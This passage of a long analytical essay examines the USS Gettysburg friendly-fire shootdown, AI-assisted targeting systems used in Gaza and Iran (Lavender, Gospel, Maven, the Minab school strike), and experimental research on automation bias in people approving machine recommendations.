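| Flight plan | Which friendly aircraft were still in the air | The Gettysburg took no part in planning the strikes, and observers aboard believed all the jets had landed |
| Operators' knowledge of the evening | Which tracks were returning jets | The watch changed as the jets came back |

The data-link outage cannot explain the error alone, because Link 16 came back more than two hours before the first shot. But the investigators also found a continuing fault in the messages that carry each jet's position and identity. The helicopter landing probably contributed more directly to the error. Ships shut down part of their radar to protect a landing helicopter, and a jet that disappears from the screen and then reappears closer to the carrier can look like a new object.

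Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, thinks faults in one Aegis computer program caused some of these failures. He made this argument in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, written months before the Navy released its findings. IFF replies, Link 16 position reports, and reports from the operators who analyze radar emissions all passed through this program, and all three sometimes got stuck there. If he is right, three apparently separate checks could fail together.

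The same fault could also disable an automatic safeguard. Eyer explains that the missile system queries a target before every shot and will not fire if it receives a valid reply in Mode 5, the current secure military mode. If the computer loses the reply, the safeguard cannot block the shot. Eyer relied on unnamed people who knew parts of the story, so his account is informed opinion. But a senior Navy officer later confirmed to reporters that the IFF problem involved software and affected ships across the fleet.

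### Faults that the operators did not know about

A crew that knows its identification system (IFF) is broken can work around it by calling the carrier, asking the radar plane, or waiting longer before treating a silent track as hostile. But according to The Washington Times, the operators on duty on the Gettysburg had taken over the watch without learning that IFF had malfunctioned.

Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the system that lets the Gettysburg exchange tracks and identities with other forces. Several operators told investigators that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system failed often. But the crew did not properly report the failures to their superiors, and the strike group left the IFF faults largely unaddressed. Eyer adds that the crew did not report the loss of another network, which combines radar data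 from several ships and could have identified the jet independently. He also writes that the Navy's engineers had delivered the Aegis program without telling the crew about its known faults.

Investigators attributed the mistake partly to "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. This belief made a missing reply seem like stronger evidence of a threat than it was. Suppose three friendly jets and one enemy missile are approaching, and the missile never answers. A working IFF system would fail to display 2% of friendly replies, while a faulty one would fail to display 70%.

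| | Friendly jets with no reply, on average | Missiles with no reply | Share of silent tracks that are missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFF works | 0.06 | 1 | 94% |
| IFF is faulty | 2.1 | 1 | 32% |

With these invented numbers, a silent track is almost certainly a missile if IFF works, but twice as likely to be a friend as a missile if it does not. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will use the first row when the second applies. If it also believes that every friendly jet has landed, it will leave the jets out of the calculation and conclude that any silent track is an enemy.

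Naval practice encouraged the same conclusion. According to a U.S. Naval Institute (1989) article, aircraft had long been expected to prove themselves friendly, and one that failed to do so would almost certainly be judged hostile. By Eyer's account, the ships were in effect under weapons free that night, which is much safer when friendly aircraft can prove their identity.

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The Patriot crews had trusted a false missile label, but the Gettysburg's screens showed the jets as "unknown", which accurately reflected the system's data. The crew concluded that the jets were missiles, wrongly assuming that the system would have identified any friendly aircraft. No public account describes Aegis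 recommending the shots.

### Did the captain have enough time?

A captain who believed a cruise missile was coming had to decide quickly whether to fire. At 300 meters per second, a missile 20 nautical miles from the carrier would reach it in about two minutes, and an interceptor would need part of that time to reach the missile. Fortune (2024) reports that Houthi fire had sometimes left sailors only seconds to decide.

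The investigators still concluded that people on watch across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" should have shown the Gettysburg's operators that the jets were friendly.

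The finding is easier to accept if we count the hours before the last two minutes as available time. The carrier's staff could have told the cruiser which jets were still flying, and the outgoing watch could have passed on that IFF was unreliable. Either message would have taken a few seconds. Once the captain believed that the jets had landed and that IFF worked, another minute looking at the same display might have made little difference.

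Eyer claims that two operators aboard had direct evidence that the jet was friendly. One had received a valid IFF reply from it before the helicopter landed. The other had recognized it by its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the report got stuck in the computer. Eyer thinks a spoken warning to the captain might have prevented the shot. The Navy has not publicly confirmed either detail, but both would fit its finding that forceful backup was missing.

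Tiredness may have made it harder to speak up or notice contradictions. Some of the cruiser's watchstanders had been on duty for more than nine hours, so the change of watch evidently had not replaced everyone. The investigators wrote that "physiological and psychological factors" may have reduced the crew's understanding of events, but they could not measure how much.

### Five minutes without a cease-fire order

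The Gettysburg's captain did not need the admiral commanding the strike group to approve each shot. Under what the Navy calls "command by negation," a subordinate commander acts, and the admiral or the battle watch captain, who follows the fighting on the admiral's behalf, can overrule any action. This resembles the Patriot's automatic mode, except that the superior supervises a person rather than a machine.

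Warnings reached the staff quickly. At 11:25 the strike group's military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that others had identified as an enemy missile. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The two remaining jets also sent mayday calls. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for suspected friendly fire.

The battle watch captain gave no order to cancel an engagement, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The second launch came 92 seconds after the first, so a clear order in that interval might have prevented it. Investigators found that the admiral should have stopped the second launch.

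A general cease-fire would have carried some risk. The group had been under attack for hours, drones might still have been nearby, and Business Insider reports confusion about whether the threat had ended. But the staff could have canceled the engagement of one track and left the other ships free to defend themselves. They also had much better evidence than before the first launch, because American pilots were reporting that an American ship was shooting at them.

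According to Eyer, at least one person on the carrier announced on the air-defense circuit that the first jet was friendly, but not persistently or forcefully enough for anyone to act on it. TWZ reports that people on the Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and that there was confusion about what the ship was firing at. A warning on a busy voice circuit could easily go unheeded because the listener had to connect it with one track among many.

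According to WHRO, the Gettysburg nearly fired at a third fighter before someone aboard yelled "abort". The other accounts say only that the ship targeted or tracked this aircraft without firing. If WHRO is right, a person in the same room prevented a shot, which radio calls had failed to do, though by then that person may also have heard that the first two targets were friendly.

### The verdict on the captain and his superiors

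The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" (TWZ quotes "responsible", but five other outlets have "reasonable") and found that people at several levels could have prevented it. They judged the decision by all the information available to the captain. This was a stricter standard than Crowe used in 1988, when he defended the Vincennes captain's choice based on what that captain believed.

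The investigators wrote that Hodges had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. They accepted that some of the earlier decisions that constrained him were beyond his control, but held that he had been able to understand and reduce the problems with his ship's equipment and crew. This criticism is serious because a captain who knows that IFF often fails can order extra checks before the first missile arrives.

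His superiors had made that harder. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The Navy had planned ten days of joint training at sea before the deployment but cut them to two because it lacked a ship to refuel the group. One strike group official complained that they had never had the chance to find out what did not work and try something else. Commanders then sent the group into combat with unresolved faults in IFF and the data link.

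Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the responsibility. He wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from the group's equipment and limited proficiency. He thought an accurate assessment would have encouraged people to question what they saw and support each other better.

Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times and TWZ write that the Navy relieved him, which can sound like a dismissal, but The Washington Times describes the end of a standard two-year tour, and Eyer says the Navy did not fire him. Before the findings appeared, Eyer had warned that the Navy might blame one captain and leave wider problems alone. The published findings are broader than he feared, but the Navy withheld the names and punishments, so the public cannot tell how it divided the blame in practice.

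### Repairs to Aegis and to training

By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including the software problem that affected IFF. It had also started 15 training initiatives under its center for surface and mine warfare. More than 30 of its surface ships had joined the sustained fighting, and officials said the combat had exposed several software faults that put crews at risk. Hakimzadeh, the rear admiral who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending the report to dozens of Navy units.

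The software repair should help most when a friendly jet's transponder replies correctly but the ship's computer loses the reply. It will not help if the transponder fails, as the Tornado's probably did in 2003, or if the next fault is in a different program.

Training could prepare crews for such failures by including equipment that breaks down without warning. An instructor could disable IFF partway through an exercise, change the watch, send friendly jets back among simulated missiles, and time how long the crew takes to discover the fault.

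## AI-assisted target lists in Gaza and Iran

The captain of the Gettysburg believed that a missile was minutes away from the carrier. An officer who approves an air strike on a building or a person usually has no such deadline, because no missile is approaching and commanders largely choose the pace of an air campaign. That officer may still have only seconds per target if commanders want to strike many targets quickly and AI software proposes them faster than the staff can examine them.

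Commanders have reasons to hurry. A mobile missile launcher can drive away within minutes, and an enemy that survives the first day can hide its weapons or use them. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads U.S. Central Command, said that AI lets leaders decide "faster than the enemy" (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). But a naval base doesn't move, so staff can check it weeks before a strike.

Official inquiries explain much of what happened in the air-defense shootdowns, but the most important claims about Gaza and Iran come from anonymous sources. The armed forces involved dispute or have not confirmed many of these claims.

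### How software proposes a target

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, describes how the Israeli system of that name rates people. The army gave the software data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and the software learned which features they had in common. It then looked for those features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.

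A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. The book's examples of incriminating features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. A civilian could do either, so a rating is at best a probability that someone is a militant.

A second Israeli system, the Gospel, marks buildings. The Israeli military has acknowledged using it. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the military wrote in a November 2023 post that the Gospel gives a recommendation to an analyst, who decides whether to pass it on to soldiers in the field.

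The American Maven Smart System combines more of the targeting steps in one program. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built it for the Pentagon. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, including satellite images and drone video. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts are responsible for confirming its labels. A user can then select a target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could hit it, order the strike and watch the result. Maven ranks the weapons by factors such as distance and time to strike.

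A person can therefore step in when confirming the label, choosing the target, choosing the weapon or ordering the strike. People can also step in during planning. Defense One (2026) describes how one staff turns the target database into a war plan and another turns the plan into daily orders for combat units. However, if all these people rely on the same database entry, their approvals may amount to only one check.

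### What six officers said about Lavender

Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. All six spoke anonymously. Four said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets and found that 90% were linked to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

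The best-known details come from one senior officer, whom Abraham calls B. He said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Later retellings have made this testimony sound broader than it was. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* attributes the 20 seconds to "intelligence officers", and Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, writes that the Israeli military admitted to poor vetting, which it has denied.

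Several sources agreed that for suspected junior militants, officers only confirmed that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Checking the target's sex could not catch these mistakes, however long an officer spent on it. Approval was therefore a formality for every civilian man on the list, if it is judged by how often a person refuses wrong recommendations.

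The 20 seconds cover only the decision that a person was a militant. Tracking software later alerted an officer when the marked person came home, and someone estimated how many civilians a strike would kill, although B. said that the army hardly considered this in the first week. The army did not have to wait until the person came home to decide whether he was a militant, so it could have made that decision more slowly, days earlier.

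If 10% of the 37,000 were errors, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. But the 10% came from one sample, and B. said the threshold changed. On days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower ratings, while superiors shouted, "Bring us more targets." A lower threshold generally produces more errors. Suppose a strict threshold marks 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 are errors, and a looser one adds another 10,000, of whom 4,000 are errors. The error rate rises from 10% to 25%, but a sample taken before the change would not show the increase.

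Some of the officers defended the method. B. trusted a statistical system more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Another said that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time. A comparison of Lavender's errors with those of officers working without it could support B.'s argument, but none of the sources mentions one.

### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces reject this account. In a reply to the Guardian, which also received the officers' testimony, the IDF denied using any AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives" or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the military could attack. The IDF said its directives require an analyst to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm from each strike.

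The first denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI center. In a recording obtained by +972, he described software that found "dangerous people" by comparing them with known militants. He also insisted that people made the decisions.

The dispute about human review is harder to settle, because officers under pressure can carry out a shorter examination than the full one a directive requires. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible. It also considers the view of legal writers Mimran and Dahan that a fuller review follows in a "target room". If so, B. may have described only a first filter, though he said a strike could go ahead after his check, subject only to the estimate of civilian harm.

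Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the officers' claims. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully assess them without access to the systems, but that the evidence suggests the military put speed before accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools used faulty data and rough approximations. The officers' testimony deserves weight because it is detailed and based on direct experience, but six officers cannot show how every unit worked or for how long.

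### Maven and the first day of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reports that Central Command confirmed that it used AI tools to manage data in the campaign and that U.S. forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the total reached 13,000 within a month.

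Estimates of how much Maven contributed differ. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system, while Cooper described the effort as nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 attack on Iraq. The two may be measuring different things, and neither figure separates the effect of the software from the effect of having more missiles and aircraft ready. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, the Anthropic model that Palantir had built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. The public record does not show how many targets the AI suggested and how many were already in the database, with the AI only helping to plan the strikes.

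Cooper said that a human always made the final decision on what to strike. CSIS plausibly argues that Maven can speed up such decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor". Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. That left about 14 minutes for analysis in an eight-hour day, so software that gathers the data could free hours for careful checking.

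An armed force can also use those hours to strike more targets. CSIS's main evidence of productivity suggests this use. In exercises, an Army targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. That comparison measures how much work a small team can do, but not how many wrong targets the team would notice.

### The hours that 1,000 reviews would take

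One person reviewing 1,000 targets needs about 5.6 hours at 20 seconds per target, or 500 hours at 30 minutes per target.

| Number of targets | 20 seconds each | 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (Iran, first day) | 5.6 hours | 500 hours |
| 13,000 (Iran, first month) | 72 hours | 6,500 hours |
| 37,000 (marked by Lavender, according to four officers) | 206 hours | 18,500 hours |

One person could do all 1,000 quick checks, at 20 seconds each, in a single shift. The longer reviews would need 42 people working 12 hours each to finish within a day. A team of 20 could give each target about 14 minutes if its members did nothing else for 12 hours. These calculations are illustrations, because the 20-second figure comes from one officer in Gaza, and no public account gives the time American staff spent on each target in Iran.

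Forty-two reviewers would be a small share of the roughly 80,000 people who CSIS estimates use Maven, though far fewer would have the right training. Staff could also review fixed targets before the war, which would spread the 500 hours over weeks. The volume of targets makes careful review impossible only if commanders change neither the pace nor the number of reviewers.

The benefit of the longer review depends on how many targets are wrong. Suppose 10% are wrong, the quick check catches none of them and the longer review catches 60%. The extra 494 hours then prevent 60 mistaken strikes, or about one every eight hours. If only 1% are wrong, preventing each mistaken strike takes about 82 hours, or two working weeks, at the same catch rates.

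Steven Feldstein, a former U.S. official now at the Carnegie Endowment, questioned the goal itself, telling O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Laurent Gisel is a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants legal limits on AI targeting systems. He is more concerned about the people who approve strikes, and told Gault that people trust such systems more when they are tired, stressed or hurried, as soldiers in war usually are.

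### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to a CNN article in Egypt Independent. A preliminary military investigation found the United States responsible, according to officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026), although President Trump suggested that Iran could be to blame.

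The best-supported explanation is outdated intelligence. The building had once belonged to the Iranian naval base next door, but Defense One reports that it was fenced off some time between 2013 and 2016. Sources told The New York Times that Central Command officers had set the coordinates using old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019, but the note was in a system that wasn't linked to the targeting data.

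A second explanation puts more blame on the people who used the data. Three anonymous sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software had repeatedly warned that old intelligence needed checking, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings gave officials a reason to look at a recent picture, though they would not have identified the building as a school.

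The third explanation is over-reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. The officials said that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed to the strike, so the evidence does not fully support Erfan's headline. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site.

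Others reject the emphasis on AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites unnamed sources who said people had failed to keep the intelligence current. Lawfare likewise blames the way the Defense Department works rather than the presence of AI in the process. According to EconoTimes, retired U.S. Army general David Petraeus said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision.

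These explanations can all be true. Software that displays a wrong database entry has not malfunctioned, but it can present that entry to a commander in polished form, alongside hundreds of others. To show that reliance on AI mattered, the inquiry would have to establish that staff checked each target less than before Maven, or that they skipped a check because they thought the software had done it, and neither finding is public.

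Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. This widely quoted accuracy figure does little to explain Minab, because the public accounts describe a building that the database listed under its former use, not a misread image.

More time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to find new evidence. Semafor notes that public information showed a school at the site and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. In 30 minutes, a reviewer could probably have found the error by comparing old and new images, but would still have approved the strike after only rereading the database entry.

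### The inquiry and the changes to Maven

The Pentagon has been slow to give its own account. An independent investigation began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. They gave their findings to Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the delay since then was for further investigation, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

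*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. A U.S. official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. Cooper testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. According to O'Connor, the Pentagon had still not released the findings by late November.

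The military changed the system without waiting for publication. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) summarizes a September Bloomberg report that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. The military also added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

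These changes address the missing evidence. A search of public sources might have found the school even though the analyst's note was inaccessible. But Maven still cannot correct the military's main intelligence databases, so an error can remain there after someone has found it. If CNN's sources are right that officials ignored earlier warnings, more warnings may achieve little unless an unresolved one blocks the strike. Bloomberg's report, as summarized here, mentions no such block.

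Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not choose or remove targets by itself. But witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, U.S. forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. According to Lillis and Cohen's CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), the report described the ship as carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The report circulated across the military, which began planning to intercept the ship.

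An analyst used an AI chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo, according to CNN's sources, cited in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026). Military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error, and officials called off the plan to board the ship. One source said that the report "almost started a war". The account comes entirely from four anonymous sources, and Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

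Keating sees a textbook case of automation bias. That is plausible, but nobody has said what the analyst asked the chatbot, what it answered or whether the analyst had contrary evidence available. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident while knowing less about where the information came from. An officer who receives the finished report knows even less about its sources, and may not know that a chatbot contributed to it.

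The later check had advantages that a Patriot crew lacks. A cargo ship moves slowly, so officials could keep examining the report while the operation went ahead, and they could recall the planes with little loss. They also questioned the claim about the cargo, which an officer reviewing only the boarding plan would have taken as given. It is not publicly known whether a routine procedure caught the error or one person happened to have doubts, which affects how much protection such a check would offer next time.

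## What experiments show about people approving machine recommendations

In an experiment, researchers can change how much time people have, how many targets they face or how much they trust the machine, while keeping the other conditions the same. A real incident seldom reveals what the same people would have done under different conditions. Researchers also know which recommendations are wrong, so they can count how often people refuse both bad and good advice. Most participants, however, have been students or online volunteers who faced no danger.

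### Errors of missing and errors of following

Much of the early research concerned cockpits, where computers were taking over navigation and fault detection. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of airline-type aircraft fly simulated flights in which they could miss a problem the automation did not report, or follow the automation when it was wrong. Making pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly improve it, but those who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

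A simpler experiment measured the effect of the automation itself. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes 80 students who each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They kept a moving target centered with a joystick, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. It failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on 6 other occasions. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

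Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events. Students without it missed only 0.18, so the events were easy to notice for anyone watching. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, even though accurate gauges or a map on the same screen contradicted the instructions.

These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. A person can therefore doubt a machine in general and still fail to check it in a particular case. Overall, the aid helped students respond correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 without it.

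### Choosing a missile from a ranked list

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, and Stephanie Guerlain studied a decision closer to weapons control. The U.S. Navy was developing a Tomahawk missile that operators could redirect in flight, and the designers had to decide whether a computer should recommend which missile to send to a new target. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, they tested this with 64 engineering students and a paper version of the display. Each student chose once with the computer's ranking of three missiles and once without it. For half of the students, the ranking was wrong because the computer's formula could not account for intelligence they had received.

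The ranking made decisions significantly faster but not significantly more accurate. Students made more errors when the ranking was wrong, and they spent no longer on wrong rankings than on right ones, which suggests that the conflicting intelligence barely slowed them down. The designers then dropped the ranking. The computer would still work out which missiles could reach the target, since that was tedious and followed fixed rules, but the operator would compare the missiles.

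Cummings and Guerlain also describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder with pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with a computer aid did better than pilots without one when the aid's advice was right, and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that an imperfect aid show the state of the aircraft instead of telling the pilot what to do.

### Aircraft identification by the public and by cadets

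More recent experiments describe the adviser as AI. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then saw a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was right.

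People with the least knowledge of AI, and the least familiarity and experience with it, switched their answer after an AI suggestion about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while those who know more understand its limits.

The curve counts switches to the right answer as well as the wrong one, so it measures reliance rather than bias. The effect is also small, and the statistical models explain only about 2% of the variation in switching. A more basic problem is that participants identified an average of only 2.65 of five aircraft correctly in untimed practice, when guessing would give 2.5, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking the computer's advice.

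In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the task with 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful viewer could verify the answer, the cadets had a predicted 8.3% chance of following wrong AI advice, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. The paper also gives lower rates, 3.9% and 9%, which include rounds with correct advice.

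This result is encouraging for the armed forces. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain it, but the experiment did not test that. The cadets were already better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the civilians, though the difference in the main result remained after a statistical adjustment for this. The cadets were also volunteers, and they took part in 2025, three years after the civilians, when AI tools were far more common.

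The cadets followed advice nearly twice as often when told the adviser had undergone "extensive testing" as when told that testing was still under way. That would be sensible in service if the description were true, but in the experiment the advice was wrong about half the time under either description.

### Less time

Those aircraft experiments cannot isolate the effect of time, because the seven-second rounds also hid more of the aircraft. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) changed only the viewing time. In it, 129 online volunteers saw pairs of face photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judged whether both showed the same person. Each volunteer gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system, and then gave a final answer. They all knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

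| Viewing time | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |

The first column of results is derived from the published averages. Shorter viewing made people rely more on the system, and the system also helped them more. This is partly because their first answers were worse, so they disagreed with an accurate system more often.

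When the system was wrong, the volunteers' accuracy fell after they saw its answer, by 44% of its initial level with 2 seconds of viewing, 45% with 5 seconds and 31% with 10 seconds. The differences between viewing times were not statistically significant, but each volunteer saw only two system errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. An earlier version of the experiment with easier faces found no significant effects of time pressure on how much volunteers relied on the system.

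Experts show a similar pattern. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists who used AI, found automation bias in its purest form in about 7% of cases. Under time pressure, the pathologists gave the AI's advice more weight, and automation bias seemed to do more damage. AI assistance also appeared to reduce the overall loss of accuracy from time pressure. Both experiments support the claim that hurried people rely more on a machine, but they give weaker evidence that hurry makes people accept more of its errors.

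### More alerts and longer watches

There is less evidence on the effect of the number of alerts. None of these experiments increased the number of recommendations while keeping the time for each one constant, so they cannot separate the effects of volume and time pressure. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that competing tasks reduce checking, and the students in Skitka's experiment had an event about every 40 seconds on top of a continuous tracking task. They tracked the target no better with the aid and did not find the work easier, so the aid did not noticeably free their attention.

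To isolate the effect of volume, researchers could give one group 10 targets and another 100, with 30 seconds for each target and the same share of wrong recommendations. If the second group caught fewer errors late in the session, the number of targets would be the likely cause. That result would be useful to commanders who approve hundreds of strikes a day.

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested people who looked for underwater threats with software that pointed out possible targets. Participants used the software about as much when tired as when alert, but fatigue made them more confident in their false alarms, which matters if a commander asks an operator how sure they are. The software did not improve detection when participants were alert. This experiment is relevant to John Hawley's concern about long, quiet shifts at a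 Patriot console, but it does not show how well a crew recognizes a false missile after hours without one.

False alarms can also make people trust a system too little. When real attacks are rare, most alarms may be false, and a crew may start to dismiss the real ones. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people distrusted a normally reliable system after seeing it fail.

### Higher reliability and rarer failures

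More accurate machines make fewer errors, but people may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

People who approve a machine's recommendations are not necessarily being careless. The table shows how often the machine would be right if it and a person independently judged whether a target was hostile and disagreed.

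| Machine's accuracy | Person is right 65% of the time | Person is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 86% | 38% |
| 99% | 98% | 84% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 98% |

An expert who is right 95% of the time should usually overrule the weakest of these machines and defer to the other two. But a person who always defers makes approval a formality, even though each decision to defer is reasonable. To usefully check a very accurate machine, the person needs a sign that the case is unusual, or evidence the machine did not have, like the intelligence reports in the Tomahawk experiment.

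Experiments are poorly suited to studying rare failures. The advice was wrong about half the time in the aircraft experiments, on 12 of 100 events in Skitka's experiment, and for 6 of 78 pairs of faces in Hua and colleagues' experiment. If the face-recognition system had made one error in 1,000, all 129 volunteers together would have seen about ten. Participants who see frequent errors have more reason to stay alert than an operator who may not see one for years, so laboratory results could underestimate how many errors that operator would accept.

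### Good advice that people reject

People also reject correct recommendations. Researchers call this algorithm aversion when the adviser is a computer. In the face-matching experiment, participants' final answers were right 79% of the time on average, but copying the system every time would have given a score of 92.3%.

According to the published counts, when a volunteer's first answer differed from the system's, the volunteer kept it about 60% of the time if the system was wrong and about 50% of the time if the system was right. The volunteers overruled the system in more than half of all disagreements, so they were not passive, but they were not much better than chance at telling wrong recommendations from right ones.

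Participants switched answers much more often when their first answer was a guess than when they felt certain. That is sensible, but the pattern was almost the same whether the system was right or wrong. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* were similarly reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first assessment, even when the advice was correct.

Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the rounds analyzed. This figure probably overstates the problem. The researchers say they used rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but their 516 cadet rounds are close to the number expected for all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). If the count includes rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer, many of the "rejections" were answers that needed no change. The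 researchers also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the AI.

They also present USS Vincennes as a case of aversion, but they are mistaken that Aegis had identified the airliner as civilian.

### Remedies and their costs

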